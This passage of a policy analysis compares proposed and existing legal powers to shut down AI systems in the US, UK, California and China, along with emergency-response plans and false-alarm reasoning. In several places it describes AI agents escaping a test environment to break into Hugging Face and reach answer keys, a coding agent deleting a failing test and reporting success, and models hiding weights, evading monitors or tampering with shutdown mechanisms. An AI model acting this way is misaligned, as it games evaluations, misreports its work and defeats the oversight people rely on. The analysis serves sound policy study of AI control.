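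Perez also studied real incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. It held 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026. Perez used 80 to develop the coding rules, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the remaining 1,400 without seeing each other's answers. Perez settled their disagreements by personal review and by rules fixed in advance, and excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

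Nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm in 972 of the 1,213 incidents, about 80 percent. Companies, regulators, courts and infrastructure providers made 209 of the 241 stops, and automatic cut-offs inside the system made the other 32. A stop was possible at least in principle in every incident. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, a means of stopping the system was available but nobody used it. The other 632 lacked something needed for a stop, which Perez classified as legal authority in 506 cases and technology in 126.

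The balance depended heavily on the kind of harm and the kind of system:

| Incidents where the means to stop were missing | Missing legal authority | Missing technology |
|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 92 percent | 8 percent |
| Societal harm | 90 percent | 10 percent |
| Informational harm | 83 percent | 17 percent |
| Physical harm | 20 percent | 80 percent |
| Autonomous systems, any harm | 14 percent | 86 percent |

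The 80 percent figure is not the share of all AI emergencies that go unstopped, because the database collects things that went wrong and is less likely to include a stop that prevented harm. Perez also did not count withdrawals made after the harm was complete, so a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot counts as a case without a stop, although no regulator could have intervened in the seconds before it.

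The finding about missing legal authority is less certain. The two models' classifications of what had stopped a system matched in about 80 percent of cases, but their classifications of whether a stop had been feasible matched in only about 60 percent. Perez rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases where the classifications matched and found that five needed correcting. The coding rules also defined deepfakes and similar material spread through online platforms as a legal gap, and Claude's stated reasons cited that rule in 331 of the 506 cases classified as legal gaps. Someone who thinks the problem is that platforms cannot reliably detect such material would classify many of those cases as technical.

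Frontier agents resemble the autonomous systems in the last row of the table more than deepfakes, but that row covers only 35 incidents. In 30 of them, the technology to stop the system was missing: 15 vehicles, 8 robots, 6 software agents and one other system. Six cases are too few to show what usually prevents people from stopping a software agent. But they suggest that a regulator with a new power to halt one may find that nobody has built a way to do it, a problem South Korea's law already has.

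## Proposed powers to order a shutdown in Congress, the United Kingdom and California

Three proposals from 2026 would avoid the gap in South Korea's law by requiring companies to build an off switch and letting officials order its use. They are a bill in the US Congress, an amendment to a British cybersecurity bill, and recommendations that California's government published in November. None had become law by early December.

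### Who the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system. The secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian networks. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July.

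The bill covers companies that offer an AI system to others through a hosted service or something similar. The system must have taken more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices, and the company must have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. A company that builds its product on another developer's model can also be covered, so several companies might have duties over the same model.

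Read literally, the revenue test leaves out new models. A model that goes on sale in March 2027 will have earned nothing in 2026, so its developer would have no duties over it until 2028 at the earliest. A court might avoid that result by counting the revenue from all of a company's models together. The secretary could also fix the problem when updating the definitions of a covered company and a covered technology, which the bill requires within 90 days and every year after that.

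A covered company would have to be able to stop inference, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The list does not mention training. The company would also have to report an incident within 15 days of learning about it.

One clause could badly weaken these duties. The bill does not count a failure to comply as a violation if a "technical defect" caused it and the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Congress may have meant paperwork errors, but a developer whose off switch failed in an emergency could argue that this was a technical defect.

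### The incidents that would allow an order

Before issuing an order, the secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. Any of these events counts, if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
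- concealment by the system of a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the event involving deaths or damage requires harm. Reuters' *AI ‘kill switch’ Bill floated by US House lawmakers* describes loss of control under the bill as a "risky action" that the developer did not intend, but the bill's definition does not require risk and gives high-stakes behaviour as one example among several. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to repair a faulty program, and the agent deletes the test that reveals the fault and reports success. The agent has pursued a goal that nobody intended and has arguably hidden what it did. Large developers probably see such behaviour often, so a secretary looking for an incident could usually find one.

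The main limit is therefore that the secretary may order only action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident", which should rule out shutting down a whole model over one deleted test. But the bill sets no standard of proof for the finding itself.

### From the order to the court

A company that receives an order must carry it out as soon as practicable, tell users, as far as it can, how the order might affect them, and confirm its compliance to the secretary. It must also preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the automatic records of what the system did. Keeping the weights makes the shutdown reversible and lets investigators study the model. The secretary must then verify compliance, for example by inspecting the site, and report to Congress. The bill gives no deadline for that report.

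Suppose the secretary orders a shutdown at noon on 1 March. The company has until noon on 3 March to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the model stays off in the meantime. If the company petitions at the last moment, the secretary has until 8 March to answer. Silence counts as a refusal, so the secretary can refuse without giving reasons. The company also has until 30 April to ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order. The court could presumably suspend the order while it considered the case, but it refused Anthropic such a suspension in April 2026 and did not rule until September.

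Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. A company that earns $500 million a year takes in about $1.4 million a day, so each day of defiance could cost it about two weeks' revenue. A company that earns $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and could lose about 15 percent of that. The secretary can impose a fine only after notice and a hearing, which might take weeks. The attorney general can also ask a federal court to enforce the order, which is more useful in an emergency.

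The bill is weakest on how an order ends. It sets no expiry date for the order, no duty to lift it once the danger has passed and no conditions for restarting the system. The company's only petition to the secretary must come within 48 hours, before most developers could have fixed a fault. A developer that fixed the fault in the second week would have no right under the bill to a decision on restarting the model.

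### Whether the bill would have reached the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. The company had been testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. According to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026), the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model combined several flaws to get out of OpenAI's research environment and into Hugging Face's production systems. There they reached a database that held the solutions to the test, so the break-in was in effect a way to cheat.

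*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the bill "addresses the problems caused by" this incident and by the June dispute over Anthropic's models. But the draft on Lieu's website is timestamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. The sponsors therefore probably settled the wording before they knew what had happened, which may explain why the wording fits the incident so badly.

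The exclusion for testing is the most obvious difficulty. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test. The secretary could reply that the bill defines red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to expose its faults, as testing "in a controlled environment", and that nobody controlled the environment once the agents had escaped. OpenAI could answer that the bill also excludes "other structured testing", which it neither defines nor limits to controlled environments. A court would have to decide whether the exclusion depends on where the incident began or where it did its damage. The second reading makes more sense because Hugging Face was not part of the test, but the bill's wording does not clearly require it.

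OpenAI could also argue that its agents had pursued the goal it gave them, since it had prompted them to carry out advanced hacking. Adam Thierer makes a similar point in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), describing a system that "was directed to do something, and then did it". However, OpenAI had not directed the agents to attack another company. The bill also lists changing safety restrictions without authorisation as an example of loss of control, and getting past the isolation around a test looks much like that.

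The bill has another gap concerning the unreleased model, because it applies to companies that offer the technology to others. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale from 9 July, so the secretary could at least have made a case about that model. The case would have been much harder to make if only the unreleased model had escaped.

The secretary could bring unreleased models under the bill by rule, but the power to update definitions does not extend to "covered incident" or "red-teaming", so only Congress could fix the exclusion for testing. It could add one sentence saying that the exclusion ends as soon as a system affects computers outside the test.

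Better wording would not have stopped the break-in. The secretary would not have known which company to send an order to until OpenAI traced the agents, four days after Hugging Face had ended the intrusion. An order could still have been useful afterwards, for example to stop OpenAI from running similar tests until it had fixed the isolation.

### Whether it would have authorised the June order

The bill almost certainly would not have let the secretary take Anthropic's two models offline in June. It requires an incident that "has occurred", whereas the government feared what hostile users might do with the models' hacking abilities. Nobody had reported deaths or damage on the required scale. People had bypassed the model's safeguards, so the model was not pursuing a goal of its own. The bypass was also found by researchers looking for weaknesses, which is arguably structured testing.

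Lieu's office complained that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic. It also said the bill would deal with deployed models that have "insufficient guardrails", but the bill's text contains no such trigger. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation made a similar mistake in his endorsement, which described the bill as a power to act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill mentions credible risk only as the point at which a company's own graduated safeguards might begin to apply.

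Requiring an incident keeps officials from acting on a vague fear, which is why Ackerman insisted on an actual attack. It also means they cannot use the power to prevent a danger that experts foresee. The requirement would not have restrained the government in June, because the bill leaves export control law unchanged. Even if Congress passed the bill, an official who could not show that an incident had occurred could still send a private letter like Lutnick's. A company might argue that Congress meant the bill's specific conditions to replace the vaguer export control power, but that argument would be far stronger if Congress wrote this into the bill.

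The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to chair their caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January. If Congress does not, he will have to reintroduce the bill and could correct the text then.

### The British amendment

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a broader power in an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, which updates British rules on the security of essential services. Sobel's new clause 12, set out in the UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), would allow regulations that let a cabinet minister order the shutdown of an AI system or an entire data centre. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer system had been compromised, that AI had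 caused or contributed to this, and that it posed a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk includes large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security and severe harm to human life on a large scale.

Under this trigger, a security breach must already exist, but the catastrophe need only be reasonably likely. A minister could have acted while agents were still moving through a hospital network, without waiting for ten people to die. The phrase "reasonable grounds to believe" resembles the wording of the regulation in *Liversidge v Anderson*, but British courts have since adopted Lord Atkin's view that judges can examine whether the grounds are reasonable.

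Sobel's amendment would also have required data centre operators to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular exercises. Scarry argues for the same kind of rehearsal before an emergency. Before restarting, an operator would have had to report on the incident and take measures to prevent another. The amendment did not say who would judge whether the operator had met these conditions, but the American bill lacks such conditions for restarting.

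The amendment would expressly give operators an immediate right to High Court review only when the government uses enforcement powers, such as closing premises because it believes an operator is breaking the rules. In those cases, the court could cancel or change the requirements and order compensation. An operator that simply obeyed a direction would have to rely on ordinary judicial review, in which judges usually ask whether the minister acted lawfully rather than whether the minister was right. The Labour MP Melanie Ward, who supported the amendment, overstated it in the debate recorded in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network/Information Systems) Bill* (2026) when she said that any operator that received a direction would have an immediate right to review by the High Court.

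Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, said the power would also help if someone were developing superintelligent AI in Britain, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. But the amendment applied only after a computer system had been compromised, and only if the AI responsible was already available to many people in Britain or to essential services, so it would not have covered a secret model in a laboratory.

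Eleven MPs from several parties backed the amendment, but the government did not endorse it. The House of Commons debated it on 16 June and passed the bill the same day. *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, by Valerie Vaz MP, lists the three amendments on which MPs voted, and new clause 12 is not one of them.

Two members of the House of Lords, Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron, then proposed a revised version. The UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) shows that the revision extended the duties to AI providers and added prison terms of up to two years. It also covered any AI system "operating from data centres", which would include an unreleased model that had broken into someone else's network. However, a renumbering error made the provision on the right to go to the High Court refer to the paragraph on prison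 terms instead of the one on enforcement powers.

The UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to Be Moved in Grand Committee* starts at a later point in the bill, so the Lords committee had apparently moved past the clause by then. A Grand Committee takes no votes and can add a clause only if nobody objects, so a proposal without government support has little chance there.

### What British law already allows

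UK ministers could probably close a data centre in an extreme case without a new law. Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make emergency regulations when an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur. The need must be urgent, and existing powers must be inadequate or too slow. Under the Act, an emergency includes events that threaten serious damage to human welfare by disrupting energy supplies, communications or health services, so it could include an attack on the electricity grid by an AI system.

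The 2004 Act has firmer time limits than Sobel's amendment. Emergency regulations lapse seven days after the government lays them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them. Even approved regulations expire after 30 days. The government may make new ones, but Parliament must approve those too. Under new clause 12, the minister would have had to send Parliament a report within seven days and try to arrange a debate, but the direction would have stayed in force without a vote and with no expiry date.

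However, the 2004 Act does not require anyone to install shutdown equipment in a data centre or to practise using it. Governments have also avoided using the Act. During Covid-19 the British government relied on public health law and a new statute instead, so the Act's strict limits did not apply. Ministers might do the same in an AI emergency. The cybersecurity bill itself would bring data centres under regulation and let ministers direct regulated companies for reasons of national security, so it may provide some of what Sobel wanted with fewer safeguards.

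### California's recommendations

Of the three proposals, California's most carefully defines what officials may do and when they must stop. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, reviving the idea of a kill switch from a bill he vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The state's Government Operations Agency wrote the resulting recommendations with advice from four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services.

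State officials could order a halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans would lose control. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the order would take effect immediately, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. After each order, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate and update the state's safety guidance.

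Unlike the American bill, this power can be used before anything has gone wrong. It could therefore have applied to the kind of danger the government feared from Anthropic's models in June, but the evidence then was a bypass that had exposed a few minor flaws, which would hardly have been compelling. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the power is for when a company refuses to contain its system. A state official would have had little reason to use it after the Hugging Face break-in, since OpenAI was already investigating its own agents.

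The recommendations would also cut the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours. Lieu's bill keeps the 15-day deadline, so a company could obey the law and still leave the secretary unaware of an incident for two weeks. The British cybersecurity bill would require a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours.

The state's evidence would come partly from licensed auditors, who would test models throughout their development and give regulators unredacted findings. Developers currently choose and pay their auditors. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. The recommendations suggest that the state could assign auditors to companies instead, which would make officials less dependent on the developer's description of a danger.

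A duty to rescind an order is weaker than an expiry date, because the officials who issued the order would usually decide whether the danger had passed. In California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) gives the power to "the state" without naming an official. Legislators could solve both problems by naming an official and requiring a court or an independent panel to confirm the order after a few days.

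Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Congress might limit what California can do. Broadband Breakfast reports that a separate federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors has since proposed letting states keep stronger rules.

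The table compares the three proposals with the British law already in force.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | British new clause 12 | California's recommendations | Civil Contingencies Act 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The homeland security secretary, after consulting two other officials | A cabinet minister | State officials | The government |
| On what trigger? | A listed incident has occurred | Reasonable grounds to believe that an AI-related breach threatens catastrophe | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of loss of control | An emergency has occurred or is about to, and the need is urgent |
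| What measures? | Proportionate action, up to a shutdown | Shutdown of an AI system or a data centre | The least restrictive measure that removes the threat | Very wide emergency regulations |
| Who reviews? | The secretary, then the D.C. Circuit | The High Court for enforcement measures; Parliament debates | The courts | Parliament must approve within seven days; the courts |
| How do they end? | No rule | After a review and repairs, with no fixed date | Officials rescind the order when the danger passes | After 30 days, unless the government makes new regulations |

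### Objections to a shutdown power

Thierer thinks officials are "far more likely" to misuse such a power than to stop a rogue system with it. The disputes of 2026 make this worry hard to dismiss. A government that had fallen out with a developer could look for a minor incident that the bill covers and use it to order a costly restriction. It might not need to issue the order, because a company that could be fined $20 million a day has good reason to agree to a request. The court that would review the order also upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic.

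But officials can already misuse powers that have fewer limits. Lutnick did not need an incident to act, and the law did not require him to consult other departments or report to Congress. A special statute would improve on that if it replaced the older powers, or at least made them harder to use for the same purpose. Otherwise, it would give officials one more option. The bill would also be safer with a narrower trigger, written reasons for every order and an expiry date.

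Thierer also doubts that the government could act quickly enough to stop an intrusion, and the Hugging Face case supports him. The best reply is that the duty to build and maintain an off switch may matter more than the government's power to order its use, because the company's own staff can use it within minutes. In the few software-agent incidents that Perez studied, the missing element was usually the technology to stop the system. Thierer warns that companies might do only the legal minimum instead of "competing on safety". That could happen with a complicated testing standard, but customers can rarely tell which developer has the better off switch, so competition seems unlikely to produce better ones.

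A shutdown can also hurt people who had nothing to do with the incident. Hospitals, banks and software companies may build services on a single model, and in June at least one company sued because it had lost the model its platform ran on. Lieu's bill requires the secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules on off switches. It does not expressly require this when the secretary issues an order, which need only be proportionate to the incident. A secretary could comply with the bill while ignoring the patients of a hospital that depends on the model. Congress could close this gap by requiring the secretary to also weigh the harm of a shutdown before ordering one. The British amendment would have allowed a court to award compensation, but this would help the operator and not necessarily its customers.

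An off switch might attract attackers. British MPs discussed this danger in imported devices during the same debate as Sobel's amendment. The transcript in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) includes a warning that Norway and Denmark had found kill switches in hundreds of buses from China, which could have disabled their public transport. A criminal or a hostile state could cause similar disruption by triggering the shutdown of a widely used model, perhaps by forging an order instead of hacking the switch.

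Under both proposals, however, the secretary or the minister would send an instruction to the company, and its staff would carry it out, so the government could not shut down a model directly. Large developers can already take their models offline, so the added risk comes mainly from the channel used to send the order. Secure lines and regular exercises would help staff recognise a false order. The shutdown mechanism must also be protected from the model it controls, since an agent that can break into another company may be able to tamper with a shutdown program on the servers it runs on.

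None of this works on copies of a model that other people have already downloaded. The American bill might even reward companies for publishing a model's weights, because a company that did so and left the hosting to others would not be offering a hosted service and could fall outside the definition. Lieu emphasised in August that "advanced closed-weight models" were already breaking into companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). That is a fair reason to begin with hosted models, which are usually the most capable, but open models catch up some months later. Sobel's approach reaches further, since a minister who can close a data centre can stop an open model running there without the developer's help, but it would not reach personal computers or data centres abroad.

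### Measures short of a shutdown

Many of these objections are weaker if officials can order something milder than a shutdown. Under the American bill, the secretary would have to consider requiring companies to prepare a range of responses: slowing the model down, limiting its users or its computing power, disabling one capability, suspending the model, shutting it down, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

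For example, suppose a model handles 10 million requests an hour, of which 200,000 come from agents that can run their own programs. Some of those agents start attacking outside companies. Shutting down the model would interrupt all 10 million requests. Disabling the ability to run programs would affect 2 percent of them, and a hospital that used the model only to summarise notes could keep using it without interruption. If the fault appeared in the latest version, the developer could also return everyone to the previous one.

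The rules would have to require companies to be able to cut off particular accounts as well as the whole system. But the secretary would only have to consider other measures, such as slowing a model down or disabling one capability, so the final rules might leave them out. Choosing among the measures also takes knowledge that officials may not have. If nobody understands how the agents are escaping, disabling one capability may leave them another route. A model that hides what it is doing can also make a partial measure look successful.

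For a suspected loss of control, it would often be safer to start with a broad halt of a few hours and narrow it as engineers work out what happened. For less urgent harms, it makes more sense to start with a warning or a slower service and go further only if that fails. A broad first halt needs a short time limit written into the law, because otherwise the official has little reason to narrow it. Milder measures need the same limit, because a company whose model has only been slowed down may find it hard to persuade a court that the case is urgent, and the restriction could last for months.

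## Emergency response plans for AI in China and proposals elsewhere

A minister can use a power to shut down a model only if somebody notices the danger, recognises it as an emergency and reaches the minister in time. Governments plan these steps for floods and epidemics. China has begun to add AI to its general emergency system. Elsewhere, researchers have written the most detailed plans for responding to a loss of control of an AI system.

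### China's four phases

China's Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for warning signs, containing the danger and rescuing people, and rebuilding. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that officials have used this sequence for natural disasters, serious accidents and epidemics.

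China added AI to its national emergency planning in February 2025, when the government replaced its 2005 National Emergency Response Plan. The new plan lists AI safety among the risks that officials must monitor, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies, according to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore. According to a summary by Chinascope, the plan covers unexpected events that "cause or may cause serious social harm", so officials need not wait for harm to occur. But the plan sorts emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and threats to public security, so officials would have to fit an AI model that escaped human control into one of those categories.

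In September 2025 TC260, a national standards committee, published emergency guidelines for companies that offer generative AI services. Suppose a chatbot starts leaking the medical records of a million users. Under the guidelines, the company should have a response team that has trained for this, and automatic monitoring should raise an alert. The team grades the incident on a four-level scale, based on the importance of the service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. A mass leak of sensitive personal data is Level 2, the second most serious. The company contains the leak, if necessary by suspending the service, and reports it to regulators. Afterwards it audits what went wrong and updates its plan.

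Several public bodies share responsibility for emergency response, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI services, and CNCERT, a national technical team that issues computer security warnings. Authorities got some practice in both the warning and response phases in early 2026, after Chinese companies and local governments rushed to adopt OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. CNCERT warned that OpenClaw might misunderstand its users and delete their emails or production data. Central regulators restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies, and an industry alliance told organisations to shut down any agent that behaved abnormally.

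### What the Chinese plan still lacks

The September 2025 guidelines do not mention loss of control and refer only briefly to AI-driven cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. A company could therefore follow every step in them and still have no plan for a model that copies itself to other servers. The guidelines' example of a Level 1 incident is large-scale misinformation that threatens national security.

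Chinese officials have since begun to fill this gap. In guidelines on AI agents issued in May 2026, the cyberspace regulator and other agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk and told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. A mandatory national standard on agent safety is being drafted, Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports. But in September the state security minister was still calling for the "swift establishment" of a comprehensive system to control AI risks, in the words of China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

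Zhang and colleagues propose to strengthen the first two phases through an existing registration procedure. Before offering a model to the public, a Chinese company must document its training data and monitoring plans. The model must also pass tests for 31 risks, which mostly concern illegal content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. The proposal would add tests for catastrophic abilities and require a safety framework that sets several thresholds above the model's present abilities and names the safeguards required at each. If a later model could, for example, give a novice real help in making a dangerous pathogen, the company would already know which safeguards it needed, and the regulator could refuse to register the model until the company had added them.

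Such a duty seems necessary, because many companies have not kept their voluntary promises. Three Chinese companies promised at the Seoul AI summit in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and none has, nor have five of the other seventeen signatories. The proposal's main weakness is that registration applies only to services offered to the public. A developer would not need to register a model it kept for internal use, even its most capable one, and the break-in at Hugging Face began with an internal test. Zhang and colleagues also concede that tests work best for dangers that somebody has already imagined.

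### Plans for losing control of a system

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 report for the American research institute RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no agreement on which warning signs matter and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. Detection depends largely on developers' own tests, and a model may behave differently during testing. Ordinary defences such as firewalls may fail if a system gains control of enough resources before anyone notices.

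*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) focuses on what happens after an incident is detected. It distinguishes accidents, such as many agents interacting faster than people can follow, from adversarial incidents, in which a system resists attempts to stop it. For accidents, it recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading when a stock market plunges. For adversarial incidents, it recommends deliberate steps of increasing severity, with officials keeping each step in place until they confirm that the threat is gone.

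The measures fall into three classes. Class 0 affects at most one data centre. Class 1 restricts networks or computing power more widely. Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure such as the electricity supply, which could endanger billions of people who depend on it for food, water and medicine. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have been a Class 0 incident, since staff ended it without touching anyone else's infrastructure.

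| Step | Somani and colleagues | Gruetzemacher |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Governments and developers agree on a definition and on warning signs; developers improve their tests | Outside the paper's scope |
| Escalation | Developers write procedures and rehearse them; governments consider mandatory reporting | Higher officials approve each more severe step, unless an automatic cut-off applies |
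| Containment | Developers prepare fast and flexible measures | Operators act within one data centre, national regulators across networks, and top political leaders on power supplies |
| Recovery | No separate recommendations | Responders remove the threat before restoring services, then use the lessons to improve the plan |

The two plans complement each other, but neither explains how an official would know which kind of incident had begun. Gruetzemacher requires "extremely high-confidence verification" before a Class 2 shutdown but does not cover how to achieve it, and admits that such confidence may not come quickly. The paper also suggests that operators might need a rule for shutting infrastructure down by default if they cannot reach the people in charge, though under such a rule a false alarm during a telephone outage could black out a country.

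Mistaking an adversary for an accident would also be dangerous, because circuit breakers reset quickly. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that hides pieces of its weights on consumer devices, along with a small program that reads the news. When the news reports that the authorities are reconnecting the networks, the program restarts the system.

This possibility makes it hard to decide when the emergency is over. A hidden system may return after measures with a fixed end date expire, but measures that last until officials are certain the threat has gone may never end. Legislators could demand new evidence at each renewal, as Ackerman's escalator would encourage, but a search that finds nothing could mean either that the system is gone or that it is still hidden. Replacing the affected hardware would give more certainty but would be enormously expensive.

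### Preparing without new emergency powers

Some American researchers had proposed a permanent body for such work two years earlier. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a fictional company whose new model speeds up AI research tenfold. Its evaluators cannot tell whether the model is deceiving them, and worried employees do not know whom in the government to contact. The paper therefore recommends a staffed hotline, inspectors inside AI companies, regular drills, and an emergency unit to forecast dangerous abilities and alert national security advisers.

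The federal government does not appear to have created the unit. In June 2026 the Commerce Department dealt with Anthropic's models by letter, and the framework that companies accepted in August divides the review among several officials, with no agency in charge. A more modest plan to gather information also failed. The Biden administration proposed requiring developers to report their safety test results and how they protected model weights, but the government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order behind it.

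Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, that governments should restrict AI lightly for now and quickly build the capacity to regulate it well later. They assume that AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, possibly within ten years. Nobody can yet predict its dangers in enough detail to write good rules. But hiring experts and setting up secure channels for information takes years, so a government that waits for clear proof of danger will start too late.

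Their programme consists mostly of ways to learn about AI and keep rules up to date:

- reporting duties, audits and legal protection for whistleblowers;
- a better-funded federal office to test models, and a reserve of private experts whom the government could call on in an emergency;
- security standards to prevent the theft of model weights;
- legal definitions that a regulator can revise.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, illustrates the case for revisable definitions. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. A regulator could have changed the $100 million threshold much faster than the legislature.

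Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out wider emergency powers, such as an expanded Defense Production Act. They cite the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as an example of how a government can use powers meant for a real emergency against a company it dislikes. They also consider the objection that any stronger regulator will look for reasons to act, and answer that elected politicians can supervise it. That answer is less convincing for supervision by the White House than by Congress, because White House officials may themselves demand action, as they did in June.

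The programme would give officials better evidence, but it would not put new limits on their powers. The commerce secretary could receive an excellent report on a model and still respond with a private letter under export law. Building expertise first makes sense, but it is no substitute for narrowing those powers. The essay's claim that governments should spend almost without limit on preparation is harder to accept, because even if the stakes are enormous, there are only so many experts to hire and some spending will do more good than the rest.

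### When most alarms are false

All these plans need triggers, and even a very accurate test can be a poor trigger if real dangers are rare. Suppose a monitoring system makes 10,000 checks on AI agents, and 10 of them involve a real danger. The test catches 99 percent of the real dangers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless cases. It will catch about 10 real dangers, but it will also flag about 100 of the 9,990 harmless cases. The share of alarms that are real is

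(0.99 × 10) ÷ (0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 9,990) = 9.9 ÷ 109.8 ≈ 9 percent.

An official who sees one alarm from a test that is "99 percent accurate" may feel nearly certain that something is wrong, though the odds are about ten to one that nothing is. If that alarm is the only evidence, a response is worthwhile only if it would prevent at least 11 times as much harm as it causes when the alarm is real. Pausing one agent for an hour could easily meet that condition, but cutting off a region's electricity hardly ever would.

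This is a strong argument for starting with small, reversible steps. Suppose every alarm leads to an hour's pause, during which engineers run a second test that is just as accurate as the first and fails for unrelated reasons. About 11 alarms would remain, of which about 91 percent would be real. If each of those led to a full day's halt, total downtime would be less than 16 days, compared with 110 days if every first alarm led to a day's halt. OpenAI's procedure similarly gives staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they pause the activity.

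The improvement depends on the second test being independent of the first. A model that recognises when people are testing it might fool both. If such models got past the first test half the time, that test would miss five of the ten real dangers, and only about 5 percent of the alarms would be real. The second test should therefore use a different kind of evidence, such as network records that the model cannot alter.

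Gruetzemacher proposes that the damage needed to justify a class of measures should be roughly as great as the damage the measures would do. If officials counted only past damage, they would act too late against a growing threat. Suppose an incident has caused $1 billion of damage, the total doubles every day, and a network shutdown would cost $64 billion. Officials would wait six days to order the shutdown, although they could have predicted on the first day that the damage would grow that large. They should compare the cost of a shutdown with the damage it would prevent, even though that requires a forecast.

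A weak alarm may justify a short stop, but rarely an emergency waiver, which is much harder to undo if the alarm proves false.

### Whether a plan limits discretion

Most of these plans organise officials' discretion more than they limit it. China's guidelines set out whom a company should call and how to grade an incident, but "social harm" is a flexible standard that an official could apply to a chatbot that had merely embarrassed the government. Under Gruetzemacher's ladder, harder decisions go to higher officials, but those officials may all answer to the same president.

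Automatic cut-offs leave less to the judgement of whoever is on duty but give more power to the person who sets the threshold. Stock market halts work well partly because the trigger levels are public, so anyone can check whether prices have reached them. If an AI threshold were secret, outsiders could not check whether it had been reached, and officials could change it without anyone noticing.

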